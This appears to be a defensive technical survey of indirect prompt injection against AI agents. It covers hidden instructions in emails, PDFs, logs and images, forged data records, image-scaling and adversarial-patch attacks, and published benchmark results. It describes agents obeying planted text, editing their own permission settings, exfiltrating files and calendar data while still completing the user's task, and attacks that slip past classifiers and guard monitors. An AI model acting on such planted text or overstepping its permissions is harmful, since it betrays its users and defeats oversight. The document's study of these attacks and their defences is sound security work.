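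Microsoft screened the emails that reached Copilot and the answers it gave, not just the user's prompt. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack still evaded a Microsoft classifier built to detect this kind of injection and got around a feature that removed suspicious links from answers.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, as Information Security Buzz reported. The company said no customers had been affected, according to The Hans India's *AI Security Alarm*. The fix stopped this particular chain of steps, but an assistant of this kind still has to read strangers' emails and private files together to answer questions about both.

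An email can hide text in the same ways as a web page, because most emails are HTML. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney at Forcepoint put concealed text in an email and ran the email through a single summariser with no safeguards. The attack worked every time. This is a worst case, but it is useful to a team whose mail tool passes message text straight to the model.

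### PDFs, project files and archives

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists PDFs and database records beside web pages and emails as carriers of hidden instructions. A PDF is largely a set of instructions for drawing characters in a given size, colour and position. Extraction software collects the characters and usually drops the rest, so white text, microscopic text and text underneath a picture come out looking like normal sentences. People already use this trick for small advantages, and Unit 42 mentions hidden requests for a job in résumés and for a good review in academic papers.

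Deleting all invisible text from PDFs would also remove text that some agents need. A scanned contract is an image of a page, and scanning software often adds an invisible layer of text to make it searchable. Without that layer, a text-only agent has nothing to read. In a legitimate scan, the invisible words match the visible ones, so a sentence that appears only in the invisible layer is suspicious.

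Coding agents have a harder problem, because some files in a software project are supposed to contain instructions for them. Many projects include a file that explains how to run the tests or which style to follow, and the harness may load it automatically. The agent should follow that file if the user's own team wrote it, but a file with the same name and format in a project just downloaded from a stranger is outside content. The agent can't tell the two apart by reading them, so someone has to decide whether to trust the project before the harness loads the file.

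Configuration files are riskier still, since they can change what the agent is able to do, for example by listing which commands can run without approval or which tool servers to start. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025) describes a month in which the researcher Johann Rehberger published a daily report on prompt injection in AI tools, covering ten tools by mid-August. In GitHub Copilot, for example, injected text could get the agent to edit its own settings so that it stopped asking before it ran commands. GitHub's owner, Microsoft, fixed that flaw, but any agent that can change its own permissions has the same weakness. A harness can avoid it by keeping those settings somewhere the agent can't write.

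A screen that checks a zip file or other archive when it arrives as an attachment can't read the compressed text inside. The agent later unpacks the archive in its own workspace and reads the contents as local files, which many developers treat as safe. An archive can also contain other archives, and the names of the files inside it are outside content too. The check has to run on each file when the agent reads it, and the files should keep the provenance of the email that brought the archive.

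### Logs that a stranger can write to

Outsiders can get text into a company's logs, though logs look like internal records and teams rarely consider this possibility. When a program fails on a piece of input, it often copies that input into the error message. If a stranger types an instruction into a web form and triggers an error, the instruction may end up in the company's log, where an agent that investigates failures will read it.

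*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models with 32 poisoned log entries and similar records, plus 10 harmless ones for comparison. Most of the poisoned entries looked like repair advice, and some of these referred to invented company procedures. Each model had tools for reading records and running commands, but the test software intercepted the commands instead of running them. Shah ran every entry five times, for 160 attack runs per model with each version of the agent's standing instructions.

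When the standing instructions allowed the agent to fix problems, models issued the attacker's exact command in between 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) of runs. GPT-4o ignored an entry explicitly labeled as an override in all five runs but obeyed one that cited a fake procedure in all five. When Shah told the agents to report their findings and not run any fixes, the rate fell to zero or nearly zero for most models, but Llama still obeyed in 30% of runs.

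Shah also counted runs in which a model issued any dangerous command, including commands it came up with itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 19.4% of attack runs and never on the harmless records, so the poisoned entries evidently influenced it even though it never copied their commands. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 15.6% of attack runs and 18% of runs on the harmless records, but the poisoning still affected it. In 8.8% of attack runs, its first dangerous command was the attacker's, word for word. The runs on harmless records also show that the agent is too ready to make repairs even when nobody is attacking it. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised an entry as suspicious, removed the web address that would have leaked data, and ran the rest of the command.

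Shah also ran all 32 entries through four screens. Two caught one entry each, one caught none, and the fourth doesn't inspect tool results. The other three detected the same instructions when Shah removed the surrounding log format. He attributes the misses to the timestamps and error codes, which make an instruction look like routine operations text, unlike the blatant examples that classifiers learn from.

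The test has limits because Shah wrote the entries by hand, several of the models were already old in April 2026, and the tools accepted any command, which a cautious company wouldn't allow. An agent that can only read logs may still write a misleading report after reading a poisoned entry, but it can't change the company's systems.

### False data and forged labels

Some poisoned content contains no instructions. The simplest case is the false account number in the supplier example. A true sentence about a changed account would look the same, so the only useful check is to compare the number with a source the attacker couldn't have written, such as the account on file or a phone call to the supplier.

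An attacker can also forge the labels that an agent uses to decide what to believe. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this agent data injection in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. A tool result usually mixes data from people with data from the system. In an email, the sender controls the body, but the mail service supplies the sender's address, which the agent relies on. In the attack, the body contains text laid out like a second email from someone the user trusts, so the model reads the single email returned by the mail tool as two.

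The difference from ordinary injection can be written with four symbols. Let *I* be the instructions in the context, *T* the data the system treats as trusted, *U* the data outsiders control, and *A* the attacker's text. In both attacks, *A* arrives as part of *U*.

Instruction injection: model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

Agent data injection: model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

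A successful instruction injection makes the model treat the attacker's text as part of its instructions. In a successful data injection, the model still follows its real instructions but relies on false information that seems to come from the system.

In ordinary software, a programmer prevents this kind of forgery by escaping, which means marking punctuation inside the data so that the program treats it as data rather than structure. A parser follows these marks exactly, but a language model infers structure from how text looks, so it may treat text that roughly resembles a new record as a real one. Choi and colleagues found that forgeries in JSON, a common format for tool results, succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts across six models, even though the punctuation was escaped. Using the wrong punctuation made little difference. The completeness of the fake record mattered more, since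 loose fake fields succeeded in only 11.8% to 20% of attempts.

The researchers demonstrated three attacks on real products and reported them to the vendors.

- A product review imitated an entry in the list of page elements that a browsing agent works from. The fake entry gave a harmless label to the identifier of the real "Buy Now" button, so an agent that wanted to read more reviews made a purchase. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.
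- A comment on a software project imitated another comment by one of the project's maintainers. The user had asked the agent to apply only a maintainer's fix, and the agent ran the attacker's command.
- The description of a proposed code change imitated the record of a completed code inspection. The agent concluded that it had already looked at the code, found the fake version harmless and accepted the real one.

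The last two succeeded against Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. By default, all three ask the user to approve commands, but the explanation they displayed came from the same mistaken reading, so a user would have seen a request to run the maintainer's fix.

A screen that looks for commands misses data injections because the attacker's text can consist entirely of names, identifiers and records. Choi and colleagues added 108 data injections to AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks for testing agents, and ran them against an agent built on GPT-5.2. An injection classifier flagged 326 of 935 ordinary instruction injections but none of the data injections. A second kind of screen, which checks whether the agent's actions still fit the user's request, allowed 94 of the data injections, and in those cases the actions did fit. It referred the other 14 to a person but gave the right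 reason for only one.

When the agent had no added defence, 0.2% of the instruction injections and 49.1% of the data injections succeeded. Training has evidently taught this model to ignore familiar kinds of planted instructions, but not planted facts. A team that tests its agent only with hidden commands could see almost no attacks succeed and conclude that the agent is safe to use on email from strangers.

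Adding an unguessable random tag to each field name cut the attacks' success rate to 28.7% and hardly affected ordinary work. The attacks that still worked mostly added an extra item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a fake payment in a history it was adding up. Strictly tracking where every value came from stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its normal tasks, down from 86.5%.

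A simpler protection is available when the decision depends on a label that the system already holds. Text that falsely claims to come from a maintainer can fool the model, but the project's server still has the real author on record. If the harness checks that record itself, as GitHub Next's filter does before the agent reads anything, the false claim can't change the decision.

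## Instructions carried by images and screenshots

Poisoned content can also reach an agent as a picture, such as the supplier's invoice image or the screenshots that many browsing agents work from. A text filter can't check the words in these pictures because the words are stored as pixels.

### How a model reads a picture

A vision-language model takes images as well as text. In a common design, part of the model cuts an image into small patches and converts them into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers in the same form as the embeddings of text tokens. The model then processes both kinds of token together. Because it has learned to connect the shapes of printed words with their meaning, it can read an invoice, and follow a command printed on it, without first writing out the words as text that a filter could search.

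A small part of a picture can have a large effect. When the model works out its next token, it gives each token it has received a weight. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, use the standard formula for these weights to explain how an advertisement can outweigh the page around it:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*)

Here *q* is a list of numbers representing the kind of information sought, *k*ᵢ is a list representing the kind of information in token *i*, and *d* is the length of each list. The weights add up to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose an advertisement takes up 20 of a page's 1,000 visual tokens. If *q*·*k*/√*d* is 6 for the advertisement's tokens and 0 for the rest, the advertisement gets about 89% of the weight while filling 2% of the picture. Real models repeat this calculation many times in many layers, so the example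 shows only why a small region can matter.

Optical character recognition (OCR) software can turn words in an image into text that a filter can check. How much this helps depends on how the image carries the attack.

| Carrier | What a person sees | What OCR finds | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable words | The words | Usually the words | A place to put an image |
| Words too faint or small to notice | Little or nothing | Sometimes the words | A model that can still read them |
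| A pixel pattern optimised to produce an output | An ordinary or slightly odd picture | Nothing useful | Usually a copy of the model |

### Words that anyone can read

Simply printing a command in an image is a fairly weak attack on good models. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier method of this kind, which got GPT-5.5 to make the attacker's tool call in 9% of cases and never worked on Claude Opus 4.7. The models may have read the words but treated them as part of the document.

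Their own attack uses a line of text in the image that asks the model to begin its reply with specific words, such as the exact tool call the attacker wants. The model can do this and still answer the user's question, so it doesn't have to switch tasks. To extract a secret, the attacker supplies the first words of a sentence that would reveal it, and the model often completes the sentence.

The researchers tested this on 100 scanned documents, each with an ordinary question from the user. In one test, the developer's instructions contained invented personal details and told the model not to reveal them. In the other, the developer allowed a tool only when the user's request required it. That attack succeeded only if the model called the right tool with exactly the attacker's arguments. A second model kept rewording the line in response to the target model's answers, for up to 1,600 attempts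 per document.

| Model | Revealed the private detail | Made the attacker's tool call | Made the tool call under the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 47% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 85% | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 96% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 82% | 85% | 1% |

These rates are for an attacker who can practise on the same model with the same question, which someone who emails a poisoned invoice to a stranger usually can't do. When Chen and colleagues moved the finished lines to other documents with other questions, the tool-call rate fell to 30% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Images prepared against Claude Opus 4.7 worked 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even a 20% success rate is high for an attack that requires only one email.

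The researchers also tested whether adding an image could make a failing text attack succeed. They simulated OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, connected to a public channel on the chat service Discord. OpenClaw wraps strangers' messages in warnings not to obey them. The attacker tried to make the agent overwrite one of its own configuration files without posting anything in the channel. Even after extensive optimisation, text alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A basic text message with an optimised image succeeded in 90% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

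In the combined attack, the text made the sender look like the agent's owner and the image supplied the tool call. Checking the text and image separately covers only part of the attack each time. The researchers then sent one such pair to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and eventually got it to download and run a malicious script.

All of these tests put the image in the user's turn. An attachment that the supplier assistant opens would normally arrive in a tool result, and Chen and colleagues expect the attack to be weaker there, though they didn't test it.

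### Words too faint or small to notice

An attacker may want to hide the line from the user. Chen and colleagues reduced its contrast in steps until its background almost matched the page. The attack's success rate fell from 47% to zero on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the type was 8 pixels high, the line still worked 76% of the time on Gemini, but only 7% and 5% of the time on the other two.

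So a team can't assume that a model will miss faint text that its staff would overlook, or that a result for one model applies to another. The researchers didn't reword the lines to suit the fainter or smaller type, so a determined attacker might do better than these figures.

### Words that appear only when the picture shrinks

An image can also hide words that appear only when software resizes it. Many systems shrink large images before the model receives them. The resizing software calculates each new pixel from several old ones and gives some of them much more weight than others. An attacker who changes mainly the heavily weighted pixels can greatly alter the small image while barely altering the large one.

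Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the security company used this on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent.

1. The user uploads a picture that looks harmless at full size.
2. The system shrinks it, and a written instruction appears in a dark part of the image. The user gets no preview of this version.
3. The model reads the instruction and calls Zapier, a service that connects applications. The agent's settings allow Zapier's tools to run without approval.
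4. Zapier sends data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

The attack also worked on Google Assistant, Gemini's web interface and several other products. Vertex AI Studio, Google's developer site, kept showing the full-size picture, so even a careful user would have seen a different image from the one the model received.

A check therefore has to run on the exact image the model receives, after all resizing, cropping and compression. OCR on the original upload would have found nothing. The safest arrangement is for the harness to resize the image once, to a size the model's provider won't shrink again, then screen that copy and send it to the model. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads to avoid shrinking them and, where a system must transform an image, showing the user the result. It considers both measures weaker than requiring the user's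 confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call.

Resizing an image can also remove a detail that a person relies on. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of visibly different images that became identical, bit for bit, once the model's own software had resized them. The two images in a pair had different correct answers to the same question, but the model could not tell them apart, however much it reasoned. The method could produce such pairs for 17 of the 20 image-processing setups the researchers examined. A manager who approves an invoice after looking at the original could be relying on a detail that the agent never received.

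How much an image must shrink for an attack to work depends on how the attacker makes it. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) blended words into busy textures such as leaves and fabric. An attack succeeded if a model missed the words at 512 × 512 pixels but read them in a smaller copy. Across four closed models, the average success rate was 58.75% at 64 × 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 × 128 and 5.60% at 336 × 336. In a web page test, an agent using Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases but took a harmful action in only 4%.

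These numbers are reassuring about pictures of that kind, since few agents would shrink a whole page to 64 pixels. But they don't show how effective the Trail of Bits attack could be, because it adapts each picture to a particular system's resizing software.

If the provider resizes images on its own servers and the developer doesn't know the final size, a detector can compare several sizes. ScaleGuard, which Zhao and colleagues built, reads the full-size image and nine smaller copies, and rejects the image if words keep appearing only in the smaller copies. It cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15% after the attackers had adapted to it once. It rejected none of 110 harmless images. Its drawback is that it must read each image ten times. Blurring, compressing or cleaning up the image in other ways made almost no difference.

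### Patterns with no words at all

An attacker who has a copy of a model can use software to calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen output. Adjusting the pixels and repeating the calculation thousands of times produces an image that makes the model write the attacker's command, though the image contains no words. OCR doesn't detect the attack because there is no text to extract.

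*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a pattern could cause real damage through an agent that operates a computer. The researchers trained a 700 × 500 pixel patch and placed it on a web page as an ordinary image. The agent visited the page while doing a harmless task, such as recording the computer's Python version. The 15 attack goals included copying a private key, changing a settings file and stopping a service. Combining these goals with two web pages, four harmless tasks and five open models gave 600 cases. The researchers measured success at three stages.

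| Measure | What counts as success | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-ASR | The model's output contains the attacker's full command | 507 | 84.5% |
| TAPR | The agent's software accepts the output as the intended action: opening a terminal and entering the command | 282 | 47.0% |
| E2E-ASR | A check of the computer afterwards finds the intended effect, such as a copied key | 122 | 20.3% |

The first drop happens because an agent's software accepts only actions in a set format, and some models surrounded the command with explanations or produced a broken fragment of it. Rendering, cropping and compression on the live web page also changed the picture slightly, so some patches that had worked in offline tests produced only stray clicks. The second drop happens because the agent made ordinary mistakes, typing into the wrong window or doing things in the wrong order, or lacked the necessary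 permission.

The overall success rate was 20.3%, but it varied widely between models. Qwen3.5-4B accounted for 67 of the 122 successes, with a final rate of 55.8%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the attacker's command every time, but the command never took effect. A team that measured only the model's output would have ranked UI-TARS as the most dangerous of the five. The attacks on it failed largely because it mis-clicked or drifted off the task. Its developers presumably want to fix those faults, so they aren't much of a safeguard.

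In one successful run, the agent copied the target file and then went back to the user's task of installing a program. A user who checked only whether the task was complete would have noticed nothing wrong.

The attack has strict requirements. The researchers trained each patch on the same open model they attacked. The patch also had to stay in its original position, where it produced the command in 11 of 12 trials, compared with none of 96 trials at eight other positions. All four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, which probably made the attack easier.

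### One advertisement on a trusted page

Dai and colleagues gave the attacker less space, only about 300 × 300 pixels on a legitimate site, such as an advertising slot or a product picture. The attacker can't change the page's code or its buttons. The attacker tries to make a screenshot-based agent take a particular next action, such as clicking a button in the advertisement when the user had asked it to add a programme to a watchlist.

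One attack method uses an image generator to alter a normal picture while keeping it natural-looking. It then adjusts some of the darkest pixels, where people are less likely to notice a change. Making one image took about an hour. On 163 tasks from real websites, with four open models running a web agent called SeeAct, the agent proposed the attacker's action in 95% to 98.3% of cases. SeeAct then has to match the proposed action to an element on the page, and after that step the rate was between 70.2% and 97.2%.

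Those results assume full access to the model. When the researchers tried images made for one model on another, the average success rate was 10.5%. On GPT-5.4 it was 8.4%, compared with 13.5% for simply printing the instruction in the same space. The images also worked less often when the agent used a different screen resolution. Chen and colleagues also found that such attacks transfer poorly between models. Two methods that optimised pixels on open models never succeeded against any of the six targets, and a third succeeded at most 10% of the time. Patterns without words are therefore mainly a danger to agents built on models that anyone can download, while printed words are the greater concern for agents built on closed models.

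Having a person review the page may not help much. Dai and colleagues showed 30 people pairs of attacked screenshots and asked which looked malicious. The participants chose the new method's image in 22 of 300 comparisons. But the alternatives were more obvious attacks, such as pop-ups and visible noise, so the test doesn't measure how often people would spot the altered advertisement by itself.

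### Reading the words out and screening them

The most direct defence is to run OCR on the image and screen the extracted text. This can catch a crudely worded command in an invoice. It also lets the harness compare the invoice's account number with the one on file.

Chen and colleagues tried several versions on the images already optimised for the tool-call test. In one, a model extracted the text and left out anything that looked like an injection. The attack still succeeded in 38% of cases on GPT-5.5, 19% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another, the target model received all the text, with a warning before and after it not to follow any instructions inside, and the rates fell to 21%, 6% and 5%. Both versions still gave the target model the original image, so a command removed from the extracted text remained in the context. If a task needs only the words, the harness could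 pass on the screened text without the image, which would also keep out wordless patterns.

Blurring the image by halving its resolution and enlarging it again cut GPT-5.5's rate to 4% but left Gemini's at 57%. Instructing the model to treat images purely as data reduced the rates to 36%, 11% and 14%. The attacker could not adapt to the defence in any of these tests, so the real protection is probably weaker.

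Text screens also tend to miss attacks in text extracted from web screenshots. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared five such screens, and the best caught 29% of attacks. The OCR model used to extract the text took 79 seconds per screenshot, though simpler OCR software takes less than two seconds.

### Asking a second model to look

A second vision-language model can inspect the picture before the agent acts on it. Du and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to detect injections in images. It flagged none of 948 harmless images and caught an average of 55% of the attacks, taking 14.5 seconds per image. Its detection rate was between 80% and 93% for the five kinds of attack that used words or fake page elements, but between 0% and 4% for the three kinds that altered pixels. A newer model might do better, but the gap makes sense because a model that looks for suspicious content has little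 to find in a slightly altered product photograph.

Some guard models are trained specifically for this work. *WARD* (2026) describes one that receives both the page's text and its screenshot and reports which of them contains the injection, so it can catch an instruction that appears in only one. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) runs its guard alongside the agent so that it adds no delay, but the harness still has to hold back the agent's action until the guard has returned its result.

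### SnapGuard: a faster check on screenshots

SnapGuard tries to avoid the cost of a second large model. It makes two simple measurements on each screenshot.

The first measures how much the sharpness of detail varies across the picture. At each pixel, the software calculates *g*, the size of the change in brightness between that pixel and its neighbours. The score is the variance of *g* over the whole image:

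φ = mean(*g*²) − (mean *g*)²

An ordinary web page scores high because it mixes photographs, text and blank space. Du and colleagues found that attacks tend to reduce this variation. Two harmless examples scored 17,360 and 16,822, and two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672.

To turn the score into a decision, the defender chooses the share of harmless screenshots, α, that the check may flag, then sets a threshold τ so that

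P(φ < τ, given a harmless screenshot) ≤ α.

With 1,000 harmless screenshots and α = 0.05, this means sorting the scores and choosing a threshold with no more than 50 below it. Du and colleagues used 0.05 and got a threshold of 4,450. The guarantee holds only for screenshots like those in the sample, so a team should use screenshots of pages that its own agent visits. An agent that mostly sees sparse login forms would probably need a different threshold.

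For the second measurement, SnapGuard checks the screenshot's text. It copies the screenshot and inverts the copy's nearly white areas, which can make faint text on a pale background legible. It then runs OCR on both versions and searches the combined text for four kinds of phrase: prompts to click or interact, requests for passwords, invitations to follow a link, and attempts to override the agent's instructions. It uses both measurements to decide whether to block the screenshot.

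SnapGuard caught an average of 66% of 2,185 malicious images from eight kinds of attack. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.75, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o. It took 1.81 seconds per image, about an eighth of GPT-4o's time, and needed no graphics processor. OCR took up nearly all of that time.

The average false alarm rate was 9%, higher than the chosen 5%, because the limit applies only to the first measurement and the word search adds more false alarms. On screenshots, which are what a browsing agent sees, the rate was 14%, so an agent that takes 1,000 harmless screenshots a day would set off about 140 false alarms. That is too many for a person to review, and blocking every flagged page would often interrupt the agent's work. The F1 score understates this problem because most of the test images were malicious, whereas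 almost everything a working agent sees is harmless.

SnapGuard caught 75% of altered product images when they were separate pictures, but only 13% of the related attacks in full screenshots. This suggests checking each image on a page as well as the whole page. SnapGuard was better than GPT-4o at finding altered pixels and slightly worse at finding most text-based attacks.

Du and colleagues found that adding random noise to the screenshots did little harm to detection, but they didn't test an attacker who knew how SnapGuard works. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for web agents, including screenshot detectors, against attackers of that kind. The attackers used ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that the user's session had expired, and revised the wording and appearance for up to ten rounds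 based on the defence's responses. An attack counted as a success only if the agent completed the action the attacker wanted, such as downloading the file or typing into the fake sign-in page, before the defence raised an alarm. The average success rate was 91.87% across ten defence setups for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% across 11 setups for agents that also receive a list of the page's elements.

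A fake sign-in notice can look exactly like a real one. The difference is the address behind the button, which is in the page's code but not in the screenshot, so a better image detector can't recover it. The browser has the address as soon as the agent clicks, and the harness can check it then, before loading the page or downloading the file.

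## Choosing and placing a screen at each entry point

Before a model reads outside content, the harness can remove parts the task doesn't need, extract a few fields, label the source, and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. The harness can also run the content through a trained classifier or ask a second model to judge it. The early steps need little compute and leave less text for the later ones to inspect, so it makes sense to do them in that order.

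### Removing text and extracting fields

Tools often return more than an agent needs. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wants someone's email address and calls a contacts tool that also returns a phone number, a postal address, a description and comments. An attacker may be able to write in any of the free-text fields, but a few lines of ordinary code can drop everything except the email address. For a web page, the harness can drop the HTTP headers, code comments and metadata, which contained most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. This filtering takes almost no computation, but it does not remove injections from the text that remains.

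Removing unneeded tools also helps. Yu and colleagues used AgentDojo to test a filter in which a model first picks the tools the user's request needs and hides the rest from the agent. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average attack success rate fell from 7.9% to 1.7%, and the agent completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks. Hiding a tool also keeps its description, another entry point, out of the context. An attack can still misuse a tool that the task needs.

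Yu and colleagues' own method, ParseData, uses a model to extract the useful data:

1. When the agent decides to call a tool, the harness asks a model what data it expects back, in what format, and within what limits. For an invoice, that might be an amount, a due date and an account number with the right number of digits.
2. The tool runs and returns its result.
3. A model extracts only the data that fit those expectations.
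4. The agent receives the extracted data and never reads the original.

A planted instruction rarely looks like a date or an amount, so step 3 usually removes it. But the extracting model still reads the poisoned result and could follow the instruction. Checking the extracted values with ordinary code would limit what the model could pass on.

Across three open models, ParseData cut the average attack success rate from 7.9–10.5% to 0.8–1.7%. But the agents also completed fewer tasks when they weren't under attack. The completion rate fell from 62% to 55% for gpt-oss-120b and from 84% to 64% for Qwen3-32B. Giving the extractor the whole conversation raised Qwen3-32B's rate to 72% but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 38% to 26%, so a team has to test both versions on its own model.

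Extraction doesn't protect against a false value in the correct format. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks to send a payment to "Doctor John" and a poisoned record supplies the attacker's email address. The paper supplier's false account number would also get through because it has the right number of digits.

### Labelling the source and adding standing instructions

To summarize an email, the agent needs to read most of it, so extraction has little to remove. The harness can still mark the email as outside content, which researchers call spotlighting. In the version Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested in *INFUSE*, the harness puts each tool result between markers that name its source, such as a file, and adds a line telling the model not to follow instructions from untrusted data. The markers should include a random string, since an attacker who can predict the closing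 marker can forge it.

Standing instructions put more emphasis on the user's request. Nguyen and colleagues enclosed the request in brackets, told the model to follow only what was inside them, and repeated a short reminder after every tool result. An older, simpler method repeats the user's request after the outside content.

These measures add a few tokens to each tool result and need no second model, but their effect varies a lot. In tests by Yu and colleagues on gpt-oss-120b, simple delimiters cut the success rate of the strongest of three fixed attacks only from 26% to 23%, while repeating the request cut it to 15%. Instructions to distrust outside content may also make an agent worse at tasks where it should follow a document, such as filling in a supplier's form.

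### INFUSE: comparing defences on the same kind of agent

INFUSE is a benchmark for agents that work through a command line. Its 40 tasks include fixing bugs, organising files and writing documentation. The benchmark also has 56 attacks, with goals such as stealing a secret key or installing a malicious package, and the attack text appears in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output or archives. The agent runs one command at a time in an isolated container, where its commands have real effects.

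Nguyen and colleagues ran 26,220 attacks on 19 models with no defence in place and measured success in two ways. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each run by whether the planted text had changed what the agent did, which gave a mean success rate of 19.6%. Separate software checked for concrete traces, such as an altered credentials file, which gave a mean of 15.4%.

The judge's rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, and newer or larger models weren't consistently safer. GPT-5's rate was 26.3%, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as steps it had to complete before the user's task. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work would usually have noticed nothing. Across all models, task completion averaged 63.2% without attacks and 51.3% with them.

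Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of robustness. A spending cap cut many of that model's runs short, leaving it less time to do what an attacker wanted. The software that looked for traces put the same model's rate at 11.4%. The judge also missed 24 of the 60 runs that people considered compromised in a sample they labelled, though the sample deliberately included many difficult cases.

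The comparison of defences used 20 of the attacks, up to ten tasks on which agents were most vulnerable, and five models. Without defences, attacks in this subset succeeded at about three times the overall average rate.

| Defence | Mean attack success on the hardest subset |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard, a general safety classifier | 43.8% |
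| Rewriting each tool result in neutral language | 41.9% |
| Source labels | 25.7% |
| Standing instructions with reminders | 14.3% |

The measures that used the fewest resources worked best. The two classifiers stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Rewriting was unreliable, and attacks on two of the five models succeeded slightly more often with it.

The effects on task completion varied by model. Standing instructions raised it by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 for GPT-4o-mini, presumably because the agents spent less time on the attacker's goals. The same instructions lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Source labels lowered it by 18.3 points for Gemma and 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini. The comparisons are slightly uneven because, for four of the five models, the researchers tested labels, rewriting and standing instructions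 on only seven of the ten tasks. The large gain for Gemini comes from comparing runs on partly different combinations of task and attack.

The 14.3% also comes from attacks that were written in advance and not designed to get around the standing instructions. *MINE* (2026) describes a harder test on Llama 3.1 70B, in which the attacker planted two passages that matched a document's topic. The attack was designed to beat a different defence, but it succeeded against standing instructions 80% of the time on short documents and more than 97% of the time on long ones.

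Nguyen and colleagues also tried two system-level defences, which restrict the agent's commands instead of inspecting what it reads. One was based on Progent, which allows only the actions a task needs, and the other on CaMeL, which fixes the permitted flow of data before the agent reads anything untrusted. Neither measurably reduced attack success on any of five models. The Progent version raised the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 6.5% to 27.1% and cut GPT-4o-mini's task completion from 54% to 17%.

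That is weak evidence against restricting actions in general. Both systems were designed for structured tool calls, and the researchers had to adapt them to free-form shell commands. The judge also counts a run as compromised if the agent adopts the attacker's goal, even if the attempt fails, so a control that blocks the harmful command may not lower the measured rate. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama with extra training against injection, was the only added defence that clearly helped. It cut the rate from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

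All these rates apply to an agent with a bare command shell. Only 22.4% of 456 successful attacks worked again when replayed in Claude Code and Codex CLI, which give the model structured tools.

### Why classifiers built for chat do poorly on tool results

General safety classifiers, like jailbreak classifiers, screen for harmful requests, but many planted instructions look like routine work. In one INFUSE attack, for example, the planted instruction is only to lower a package's version number.

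Even classifiers made to detect prompt injection have trouble with tool results, because the results don't look like their training text. A tool result is often field names, brackets, identifiers and status codes with a little prose between them. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) describes a tool that returned a message confirming a password change. PIGuard, an injection classifier, gave this harmless message the highest possible score, 1.00. A harness that dropped flagged results would have failed the user's task even though there was no attack.

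At their default settings, the classifiers in that study caught many injections but also flagged about a fifth of harmless tool results. With a threshold strict enough to make false alarms rare, they missed almost every injection. But at the same false alarm rate, PIGuard caught nearly every injection in BIPIA, a popular collection of poisoned emails and tables. A high score on a public collection is therefore a poor predictor of how well a classifier will work inside an agent, especially if the classifier's training data overlapped with the collection.

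The screens that Shah tested on log entries showed the same weakness. Chen and colleagues' WebAgentGuard paper reports that Llama Guard 3 Vision, an existing guard model, had an F1 score of only 0.027 on attacks against web agents.

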